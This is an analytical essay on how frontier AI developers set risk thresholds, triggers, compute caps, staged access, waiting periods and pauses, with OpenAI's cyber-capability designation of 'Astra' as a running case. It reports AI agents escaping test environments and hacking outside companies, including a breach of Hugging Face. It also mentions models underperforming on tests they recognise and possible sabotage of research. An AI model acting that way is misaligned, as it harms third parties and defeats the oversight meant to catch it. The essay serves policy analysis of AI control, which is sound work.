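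Most AI companies do not decide how much risk to tolerate. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these companies use capability as a proxy for risk, whereas older industries state an acceptable probability of harm. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

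AI companies have no comparable accident record to calculate such figures from, so the omission is understandable. But a capability's danger depends partly on how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets are defended. Without stating how much risk it will accept, a company can show that its safeguards have improved but not that they are good enough.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

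Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can do either of two things:

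- Find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.
- Devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model or uses it internally on a large scale. At Critical, the most serious level, it also needs safeguards during development. It committed to "halt further development" until it had specified what those safeguards should be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that this left Critical without a condition for restarting development. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

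OpenAI's leaders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold after its internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, not just a single score, and makes a recommendation. The company sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, and the group can ask for a deeper examination by experts. Relying on judgment lets the group and the leaders discount a flawed test, but it also leaves them to decide what counts as "many" systems or a "hardened" one.

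The 2023 edition also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they played no part in its operations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that this was a loss because the lower levels helped people think about how capable different models were. The change also weakens early warning, because outsiders no longer see a model move between levels before it reaches High.

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability in February 2026. It announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. The finding was preliminary, based on a few days of tests, but OpenAI still paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

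Twenty-five days later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it wrote an attack that escaped a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

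These results are impressive, but the published examples cover far fewer systems than the "many" in the definition. OpenAI seems to have chosen caution in light of the remaining doubt.

OpenAI's response was less strict than the 2025 wording suggests. The company paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. On 1 September it said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting its framework on 18 August. OpenAI was therefore working out its rules for the Critical level when it already had a model that might have reached that level.

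OpenAI published something like a key control indicator. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the announcement doesn't give a minimum refusal rate that Astra had to reach. At a 91.5% refusal rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. So OpenAI also relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch what the model doesn't refuse.

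### When an uncertain alarm justifies a halt

"Cannot rule out" could describe a danger that is remote or one that is almost certain. To decide whether to halt, a developer has to know how likely the danger is and compare the harm of halting unnecessarily with the harm of continuing when the danger is real.

Let *p* be the probability, before a test, that the model is dangerous. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed warning. The *likelihood ratio*, *R*, is how many times more probable the test result would be if the model were dangerous than if it were safe. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after the test are *R* × *p* / (1 − *p*). Halting has the lower expected cost when those odds are greater than *F*/*M*, which gives the rule:

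Halt if *R* > (1 − *p*)*F* / (*pM*)

Suppose *p* is 0.01, a false alarm causes a loss of 20 and a missed warning causes a loss of 500. The likelihood ratio needed to justify halting is (0.99 × 20) / (0.01 × 500), or about 4. If a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 8, so the developer should halt.

About 93% of these alarms would be false. Out of 10,000 models, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 80 of those along with 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. Halting after an alarm is still the better choice, because the expected loss is about 19 from halting and about 37 from continuing. With these losses, halting is better whenever the chance of danger is above 3.8%.

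A high proportion of false alarms therefore doesn't show that a trigger is too sensitive. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. If a missed warning cost only 200, the required ratio would be 9.9, and the same alarm would not justify a halt. For frontier models, nobody can measure *p* or *M* with much confidence. The rule is most useful for finding out whether people disagree about the test, the initial probability or the costs.

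It also shows why a developer might want more than one trigger. Suppose restricting a model to a few testers causes a loss of 1 if the model is safe and prevents a fifth of the harm if it is dangerous. The restriction is worthwhile once the ratio is about 1, while a full halt is better only above 4.7. OpenAI's conduct in August fits this pattern. It tightened security on preliminary evidence and kept gathering more evidence before it made the designation.

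### Kaivanto's red, amber and green lights

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies the same rule to regulators, using a method called signal detection theory. In the simplest version, safe and dangerous products produce two overlapping bell curves of test scores. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the test's *discriminability*, *d*′. If *K* is the likelihood ratio needed to justify a halt, the best cut-off, measured from the average score of a safe product, is:

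Cut-off = *d*′/2 + ln(*K*)/*d*′

If the cut-off is so low that practically any score would lead to intervention, Kaivanto's regulator gives a red light without waiting for better science. If it is so high that practically no score would, the regulator gives a green light. In between, the regulator gives an amber light, which means waiting and monitoring.

The same losses can produce all three. In every row of this table, the loss is 20 for a false alarm and 500 for a missed warning. Only the initial chance of danger and the quality of the test vary.

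| Initial chance of danger | Weak test (*d*′ = 0.2) | Strong test (*d*′ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Green: practically no score leads to a halt | Amber: halts 5% of safe products and 62% of dangerous ones |
| 10% | Red: practically every score leads to a halt | Amber: halts 31% of safe products and 93% of dangerous ones |

With the weak test, people who start from 1% and 10% give opposite answers that no plausible result would change, whereas with the strong test both answers depend on the result. Kaivanto expects a similar split when people lose trust in science, because they treat a test they don't believe as having zero discriminability. Better tests could therefore reduce disagreement about AI even among people who never agree on how likely disaster is, provided they trust the testers.

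Kaivanto concludes that mild versions of the precautionary principle and the innovation principle are compatible, since the same comparison of losses can justify either stopping or proceeding. This only works if the losses are finite. People who regard a harm as infinitely bad, or the freedom to innovate as infinitely valuable, will not accept any trade-off between the two.

He uses the model to explain *regulatory sandboxes*, in which firms test a new product on a small scale under a regulator's supervision, usually for about six months. (These differ from the isolated computer environments that developers call sandboxes.) Britain's medicines regulator, for instance, launched one for medical AI in 2024. Keeping the trial small limits the harm from mistakes, so the regulator can stay at amber while it learns more. In the red case above, a trial small enough to reduce the cost of a missed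 warning from 500 to 180 would bring the required ratio to 1, well inside the amber range.

Kaivanto doubts that this approach can work for frontier models themselves. People can use a general-purpose model in so many ways that a regulator can't list the possible interventions or estimate what each mistake would cost. Models also spread easily across borders. He thinks sandboxes suit specific applications better.

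Kaivanto's objection also limits how far anyone can use his model to set a single trigger for a whole frontier AI system. It applies less to narrower decisions, such as whether to give a hundred testers access for a month, but he expects interest groups to contest the costs and probabilities even in those cases.

### How many alarms turn out to be false?

If most past alarms about new technologies had been false, that would be a reason to demand stronger evidence before acting. For the European Environment Agency's second volume of *Late Lessons*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013) reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They judged that only four were genuine cases of unnecessary regulation: the American response to swine flu in 1976 and measures concerning saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. The other cases included real risks, questions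 scientists had not yet settled, and alarms regulators had never acted on.

Four out of 88 is about 5%, but we can't treat this as the rate at which alarms prove false, because Hansen and Tickner began with cases that critics had chosen to complain about, not with a representative sample of precautionary measures. A firm may abandon a harmless product after a bad early test, and nobody will ever list it as a false alarm. Scientists may also lose interest in a substance once a government has restricted it, which leaves open whether it was harmful. The review is good evidence that many alleged false alarms are mislabelled, but it can't provide a false-alarm rate for the rule above.

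AI companies could collect better evidence by recording each time a model approached a threshold, how they responded, and what they later learned about the danger. They would need to include the cases in which nothing happened.

### How large should the safety buffer be?

The trigger also has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months and a developer needs *T* months to put safeguards in place. During that time the capability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*), so to stay at or below the dangerous level the developer has to act at:

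Threshold = dangerous level × 2^(−*T*/*d*)

With six months to respond and a doubling time of four months, the threshold is 2^(−1.5), or 35% of the dangerous level. If the developer tests only every three months, a model could cross the threshold just after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. Those three months bring the total to nine and lower the threshold to 21%.

METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months. If a horizon of 100 hours were dangerous, the developer would have to act when it reached about 21 hours, which is more than METR can measure reliably.

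Other sources of error lower the threshold further. If AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to two months, the threshold would drop from 21% to 4%. If users later found ways to get twice as much out of the model as the testers did, the developer would have to halve the threshold again. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The formula also assumes steady growth, so a sudden jump between two tests could take a model past the whole buffer.

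Among the companies that used to publish numbers for their tests, Anthropic had the clearest buffer, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. It was measured in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase and aimed for triggers that left a sixfold buffer, which put them at about 17% of the dangerous level. In the worst case, effective compute would grow fourfold between reaching the trigger and the next test, leaving only a factor of 1.5 for the response. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, Anthropic would have about two months to respond.

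OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) also tied tests to effective compute. All three companies later changed their rules.

| Company | First published rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, with a sixfold buffer | 2024: test after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining, and forecast progress until the next test |
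| Google DeepMind | 2024: aim to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: test regularly, with an alert level meant to give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level |
| OpenAI | 2023: test whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major breakthrough in algorithms | 2025: test before each release that could plausibly cross a threshold, and during development if the model might already pose a severe risk |

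Relying less on compute made sense. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before, so a model could become dangerous before its developer reached the next scheduled test. But the newer rules contain fewer numbers, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a buffer is large enough.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. Tying reviews to how much access a model is about to get is sensible, but a model can still improve a great deal during a long research stage, before the first of these reviews.

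Astra's history suggests that companies may need longer to prepare than they expect. OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical about six months after it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. With a four-month doubling time, capability would have grown nearly threefold in that period. OpenAI still needed to pause work and strengthen its security when the warning came.

### Who pays for each mistake

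The developer bears much of the burden of a false alarm, through idle computers, delayed research and lost sales, but its customers bear some too. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), someone using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. Security staff may also have to wait for a tool that would help them find flaws before attackers do.

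Outsiders suffer most of the harm from a missed warning, as Hugging Face did in July, so a self-interested developer will require stronger evidence before halting than society would want. In the earlier example, suppose the developer bears the full loss from a false alarm, 20, but only 50 of the 500 that society loses from a missed warning. It would then need a likelihood ratio of about 40 to halt, so it would ignore the alarm with a ratio of 8, which justifies a halt for society as a whole. That alarm would be enough only if the developer bore about half the loss from a missed warning. Legal liability could raise its share, but a company can't compensate everyone for a catastrophe if the damage exceeds its assets.

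Competition pushes in the same direction, because halting prevents less harm if a rival will release a similar model anyway. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are a useful limit, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that when developers measure risk against one another's models, total risk can keep rising while each new model seems to add little.

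The pressure to move a threshold grows as a model approaches it. By then, halting would mean giving up a specific product and a specific amount of revenue, while the harm is still hypothetical. Staff also learn more about the model and may sincerely conclude that they set the threshold in the wrong place. Outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from a convenient one. OpenAI was rewriting its framework as Astra neared Critical, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards in February 2026.

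Neither change proves bad faith. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would revise the framework, and it still labeled Astra Critical, which brought extra restrictions. But the label didn't prevent Astra's release, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if its rules required a long and expensive halt. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch. A company that wants outsiders to trust a revised threshold could keep applying the old one to any model already in training, and publish what each version would have required.

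## Limits that can be tightened or loosened

When a signal crosses its threshold, a developer or regulator can often tighten limits instead of halting work altogether. They can shrink the next training run, give fewer people access, cut off an agent's internet access, or wait before using a new model in research. If the alarm was false, they can undo the change. These limits apply at different stages of a model's development and use, and they fail in different ways.

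### Caps on computing power

A compute cap limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model. Engineers estimate how many operations a training run needs by multiplying the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens it is trained on, then by six. A model with a trillion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would fall just under a cap of 10²⁶.

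A regulator could instead limit how fast the largest training runs grow, or how many chips one company holds, an option listed in *AI breakout time*. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes controlling how companies divide their compute. In its main example, a company uses at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The government would adjust these shares as it measured progress. The company would have to publish its safety research, with limited exceptions. It would therefore gain little by passing off capability work as safety work, because its rivals would get the results too.

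The best argument for compute caps is that outsiders can check them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. If each chip completes 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about 116 days, and a company with 10,000 chips would need more than three years. An inspector who can count chips and read electricity meters can therefore rule out a very large run without testing the model.

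Better algorithms weaken a compute cap over time. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. After two years, developers could do with a fixed cap what would take nine times as much compute today. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute, which combines both gains, doubles every 3.3 months. Limiting the growth in training compute to twofold a year would lengthen the doubling time to 4.6 months, and freezing training compute would lengthen it to 7.6 months. A freeze might slow growth somewhat more than this, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms.

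Existing laws mostly use compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, includes the complaint that sample legislation circulated by Anthropic defines frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, although today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. As training runs grow, a duty that starts at a fixed threshold applies to more and more developers, while a cap at the same number permits more and more capable models.

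Amodei would rather have an agency set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that exceed them without corresponding improvements in safety and security. According to Hot Air, the agency could block a model even if it posed no imminent risk. Diario TI notes that he proposes no specific values for the thresholds.

His preference fits the aim of his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which was to slow capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. A compute cap applies regardless of how well a model is guarded, whereas a developer can satisfy a threshold by improving its safeguards. A threshold also covers gains from better algorithms and reinforcement learning, which a cap on pretraining misses. Developers already have some practice with capability thresholds, since every company policy examined in METR's *Common Elements of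 Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) used them.

Capability thresholds depend on reliable tests, and models that recognise a test may underperform on it. A regulator could use thresholds for most decisions and keep a high compute cap as a backstop. Liability can make regulation tighten more gradually as systems approach the cap. Keep the Future Human, an essay that proposes caps, would make developers of the most advanced systems liable for harm even when they were not at fault. Models trained with less than a tenth of the capped compute, or some smaller fraction, would be exempt from this stricter rule.

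### Staged access

Staged access limits who can use a model and which functions they can use. A company might start with a few employees, then add outside testers, then customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and then the public. At present, companies mostly set these tiers themselves. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the release pause will last until the company's misuse classifiers improve.

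A good record in one tier is the usual reason for opening the next, but a small tier is more useful for learning how the model behaves than how criminals will use it. If 1,000 trusted users cause no serious misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Among 10 million members of the public, that would be 30,000 people. The public rate might be even higher, because the company chose its trusted users for being unlikely to misuse the model.

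Criminals can get around the tiers by stealing or buying a trusted user's account. Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from causing harm on its own during testing, as several did in 2026.

Holding a model back can shrink a developer's lead over its competitors. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Security staff who would have used the model to find flaws had to wait.

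### Limits on tools, internet access and autonomy

Developers can also limit what a model can do while it works. They decide which websites an agent can reach, which passwords it holds, which actions need a person's approval and how long it can run unattended. They can change most of these settings within minutes, so tightening them is the natural first response to an alert about an agent's behaviour.

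The main weakness of adjustable limits is that their settings may not be what staff think. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company after a "misconfiguration" gave it internet access during tests by Irregular. Irregular had also worked on the tests behind Anthropic's incidents. In September Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two, so withholding passwords from an agent provides little protection if the agent can reach the internet.

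A network block is more reliable if it runs on equipment the agent cannot alter and staff try to bypass it before each test. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The clusters are meant to keep thieves out, but the same separation could also leave an agent with fewer ways to reach the outside.

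Limits on autonomy take up staff time. In Anthropic's Opus 4.7 run, a rule requiring approval after every 20 actions would have brought in a person after Claude found the real company but before it downloaded users' email addresses. It would also have required 103 approvals in that run, and people who approve a hundred harmless requests tend to stop reading them. Requiring approval for particular actions, such as using a password the agent has found, would produce fewer and more informative requests.

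### The size of a reinforcement-learning run

A developer can limit the number of attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, the compute it uses, or the length of the tasks. OpenAI used such a limit in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned run.

The limit works best when it is raised in steps. Suppose a developer wants a training run 64 times as large as its last one. If it makes the whole increase at once, it may learn about a dangerous ability only at the end. Pausing to test after each doubling would take six tests, which add 12 days at two days each. Staff can save a copy of the model at every step and go back to the previous one if a result is bad.

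The size of a training run is only a rough guide to its danger. A short run that accidentally rewards cheating can do more damage than a long run on school arithmetic. Anthropic's decision to pause its higher-risk training environments targeted the danger more directly, because it depended on what the model was learning.

This limit would be hard for outsiders to check because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks much like serving customers. AI Futures Project warns that a developer could also have another company generate the attempts and send back the graded results. The group would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

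### The waiting period

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, except for alignment, security and safety work. Because the wait is an experiment, the company can change or drop it. The law Amodei proposes would start with a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days" for any significantly more capable frontier model, and an agency could then lengthen it substantially. The law would probably include narrow exceptions for safety work.

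If all progress waits for the newest model, the effect is easy to calculate. With a development cycle of *C* days and a wait of *W* days, each generation takes *C* + *W* days, so:

Pace = *C* / (*C* + *W*)

The table gives the pace as a percentage of what it would be without a wait.

| Development cycle | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |
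| 14 days | 50% | 19% | 13% |

The same wait restricts development more as development gets faster. However fast AI becomes at research, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development therefore have less reason to object to the rule, because they expect the cycle to stay long anyway.

In practice, though, not all progress waits for the newest model. Researchers keep working with the previous one, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports a similar admission by Amodei about Anthropic's pretraining delay, which smaller-scale research will partly offset. Suppose work continues at a fraction *s* of its normal speed during the wait. As long as the company cannot finish the next model before the wait ends:

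Pace = *C* / (*C* + (1 − *s*)*W*)

If *s* is 0.8, a 14-day wait in a 90-day cycle cuts the pace only to 97%, and a 90-day wait cuts it to 83%. With a 14-day cycle and a 90-day wait, the company could build the next model in 17.5 days without using the newest one, so the pace would be 80% instead of 13%. The company could not sustain this pace indefinitely, because it would rely on an older and older model while newer ones waited, and *s* would fall.

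Nobody has published a value of *s* for Anthropic. Several generations of models contributed to the doubling of pace that METR estimated, so going without only the newest one for two weeks should reduce the pace by much less than half. For now, the 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic by a few percent at most.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. When an atom in the reactor splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. If each split causes *k* more on average, and generations are τ seconds apart, the reaction rate changes by a factor of *k*^(*t*/τ) in *t* seconds. Control rods absorb neutrons and so reduce *k*. If operators push them in far enough, *k* falls below 1 and the reaction dies out.

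A waiting period lengthens τ instead. If each model still makes the next one easier to build, growth continues, but more slowly. The closer equivalent in a reactor is the small share of neutrons, less than 1%, that emerge seconds late. Without that delay, the reaction could grow too fast for operators to move the rods in time. A waiting period can likewise give people time to use another control, such as a block on training, but it cannot replace that control.

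An agency that sets the wait has to decide whether to slow the pace by a fixed proportion or keep a minimum time between generations. To halve the pace, it should make the wait equal to the cycle, so that both shrink together. If it wants at least 180 days between generations, the wait has to grow from 90 days to 166 as the cycle shrinks from 90 days to 14. The second aim makes more sense if the worry is that people can't keep up.

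The exemption for safety work gives safety researchers a head start, but it is the easiest part of the rule to abuse. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. The line between safety work and other work is unclear even to someone acting in good faith. For example, Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments to make its models better aligned, but better environments can also make models more capable.

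A developer could also avoid the wait by releasing a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the one before. Five successive 10% improvements compound to 61%. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait.

AI Futures Project suggests a stricter rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them, which would give society more time to respond. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Auditors would have to judge what counts as AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do.

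Long waits also shrink a country's lead. At half pace, American companies would lose six months of progress in a year, and Amodei puts their lead over Chinese companies at six to twelve months. AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. That would reduce the loss, but it is uncertain by how much.

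### Altman and Brockman's evolving limits

A few hours after Amodei published his essay on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows, and as people become more capable.

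Their second principle is closer to existing practice. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations, and the test for the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

These are two different limits, and only the second has an obvious way to be met, because a developer could in principle show that its monitors work. But perplexity cannot measure how far a model is ahead of people, because people are already worse than fairly small language models at predicting the next token. Altman accepts that the details are missing. In a post on X quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he calls the proposal a "high-level idea" and expects monitorability and alignment to limit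 progress in the immediate term. He leaves it to society to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

Rep. Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If Altman and Brockman are right that even an aligned system could escape control, better alignment alone would not justify loosening the ban, and making it permanent is easier to defend than it first appears. But a permanent ban would also deny people the benefits of superintelligent AI if they later found a reliable way to stay in control.

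### Which limit suits which warning

| Limit | Delay before it acts | Reversibility | Ease of checking from outside | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Months, because it affects only future models | Easy to lift, but lost training time takes months to recover | Good for very large runs | High: idle chips and later benefits for everyone |
| Staged access | Minutes to days | Easy, until someone publishes or steals the weights | Moderate, with access to account records | Moderate: lost sales, and defenders who have to wait |
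| Limits on tools and autonomy | Minutes | Very easy | Poor without live access to the systems | Low: interrupted tasks |
| Size of a reinforcement-learning run | Hours to days, at the next saved copy | Easy, by resuming from that copy | Poor | Moderate: a delayed model |
| Waiting period | None for a new model, but it does nothing about models already in use | Ends by itself | Good for the dates, poor for what staff do with the model | Low for 14 days, high for 90 if cycles are short |

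The limits that act fastest are mostly the hardest for outsiders to check. A developer can take its agents offline within minutes of an alert, but the public has to trust that it did. A government can check a compute cap more easily, but a cap doesn't stop a model that is already misbehaving. Tool limits therefore suit sudden warnings about behaviour, while compute caps and waiting periods suit gradual warnings, such as a rising rate of progress.

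### Why loosening should be harder

Under the expected-cost rule for halting, a limit should be imposed when the probability of danger rises above a threshold and lifted when it falls below the same threshold. But the rule leaves out several factors that make it sensible to use two different thresholds.

Measurements are noisy. Suppose a model's true score is 50, repeated tests scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5, and the limit tightens above 50 and loosens below it. Half of all tests would fall on each side, so the developer would keep tightening and loosening the limit. If the limit tightened above 60 and loosened below 40, only about 2% of tests would change it. Engineers call such a gap *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

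A limit also keeps developers from seeing the evidence that would show whether it is still necessary. Agents without internet access cannot attack outside companies, so a month without incidents is weak evidence of what they would do online. Before loosening a limit, a developer needs positive evidence, such as results from a trial in which a few closely watched agents get their access back. Loosening a limit too early can also be harder to correct than keeping it too long, because staff can lift a needless restriction later but cannot undo the publication of a dangerous model's weights.

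A limit becomes a *ratchet*, a mechanism that turns only one way, when people can tighten it but in practice never loosen it. This can happen if getting the evidence for loosening it requires doing what it forbids, or if officials are blamed for accidents but not for lost benefits. It can also happen if reviews are too slow. Suppose two false alarms a year each lead to a new restriction that cuts the pace of research by 10%. If reviewers lift each restriction after nine months, an average of 1.5 are in force and research runs at about 85% of its normal pace. If reviews take three years, six are in force and the pace falls to 53%.

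A ratchet can also loosen limits. OpenAI's rule lets it relax safeguards after a less careful rival releases a model. If every developer had a similar rule, each could loosen its safeguards in response to the others.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should adopt rough rules early and keep revising them. He suggests that critics focus less on the rigor of the first version than on how often companies revise it and whether they resolve its open questions. This is good advice for adjustable limits, provided the revisions do not all favor the company.

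A fixed review date helps against both kinds of ratchet if somebody must decide on that date whether to keep, tighten or loosen the limit, and must publish the reasons. A developer can stall to get the limit lifted if it lapses when nobody acts, and its supporters can stall to keep it forever if it continues by default. Extending the limit once, for a short fixed period, while an outside reviewer decides would leave neither side much to gain from delay.

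## Pauses in AI development

A pause takes one activity down to zero for a time, where the other adjustable limits only reduce it. The word covers very different arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026, but they stopped different activities and restarted them on different evidence. Whoever designs a pause has to settle five things:

- The trigger. An incident is hard to dispute but has usually done some harm already. A test result comes earlier and is easier to argue with.
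- The activity. A halt to pretraining leaves reinforcement learning, internal use and release untouched, and the idle chips and staff can move to whatever is still allowed.
- The length. A fixed end date lets everyone plan, but it can arrive before anyone has solved the problem.
- The restart condition. "Until we are satisfied" and "until our agents fail to escape in 1,000 attempts" are both conditions, but a developer can find out that it has failed the second.
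- The confirmation. Somebody has to establish that the work really stopped and that the developer met the condition.

The planned length of a pause can conflict with the condition for ending it. A developer might promise to resume after six weeks, but also not to resume until a repair is finished. If the repair takes ten weeks, the developer has to break one of those promises.

### The open letter of March 2023

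The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May, 27,565 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Several DeepMind researchers signed, but the published list of prominent signatories includes no leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

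The letter is clearest about which activity should pause. It covers only the largest new models, not AI development in general. Even so, OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so a rival could not be sure whether its next model would count as "more powerful".

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause based on a broad judgement that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" while labs raced one another. It specified no measurement, so nobody could have said what result would have made the pause unnecessary.

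The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause of at least six months, during which labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It didn't specify whether the pause should continue if the protocols weren't ready. Nobody had a method for showing that a system met this standard in 2023, and that is still true. Taken literally, the requirement could have turned the six-month pause into an indefinite ban.

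The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all key actors. It also called for outside experts to audit safety protocols, but did not specify who would inspect the labs for compliance with the pause or how. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

No major developer paused. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. By the spring of 2024, Google and Anthropic had released models that they reported to be better than GPT-4.

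The proposed six-month pause never happened. The proposal may have had more effect as publicity, though that effect is hard to separate from ChatGPT's. Britain held the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three days before the six months would have ended. The policy introduced a different kind of pause, which would start only if a company's safeguards fell behind its models.

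### OpenAI's pauses, July to October 2026

OpenAI stopped work in 2026 because its agents had attacked another company. From 11 to 13 July, agents it was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that Hugging Face's AI was integral to detecting and investigating the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company worked out on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents.

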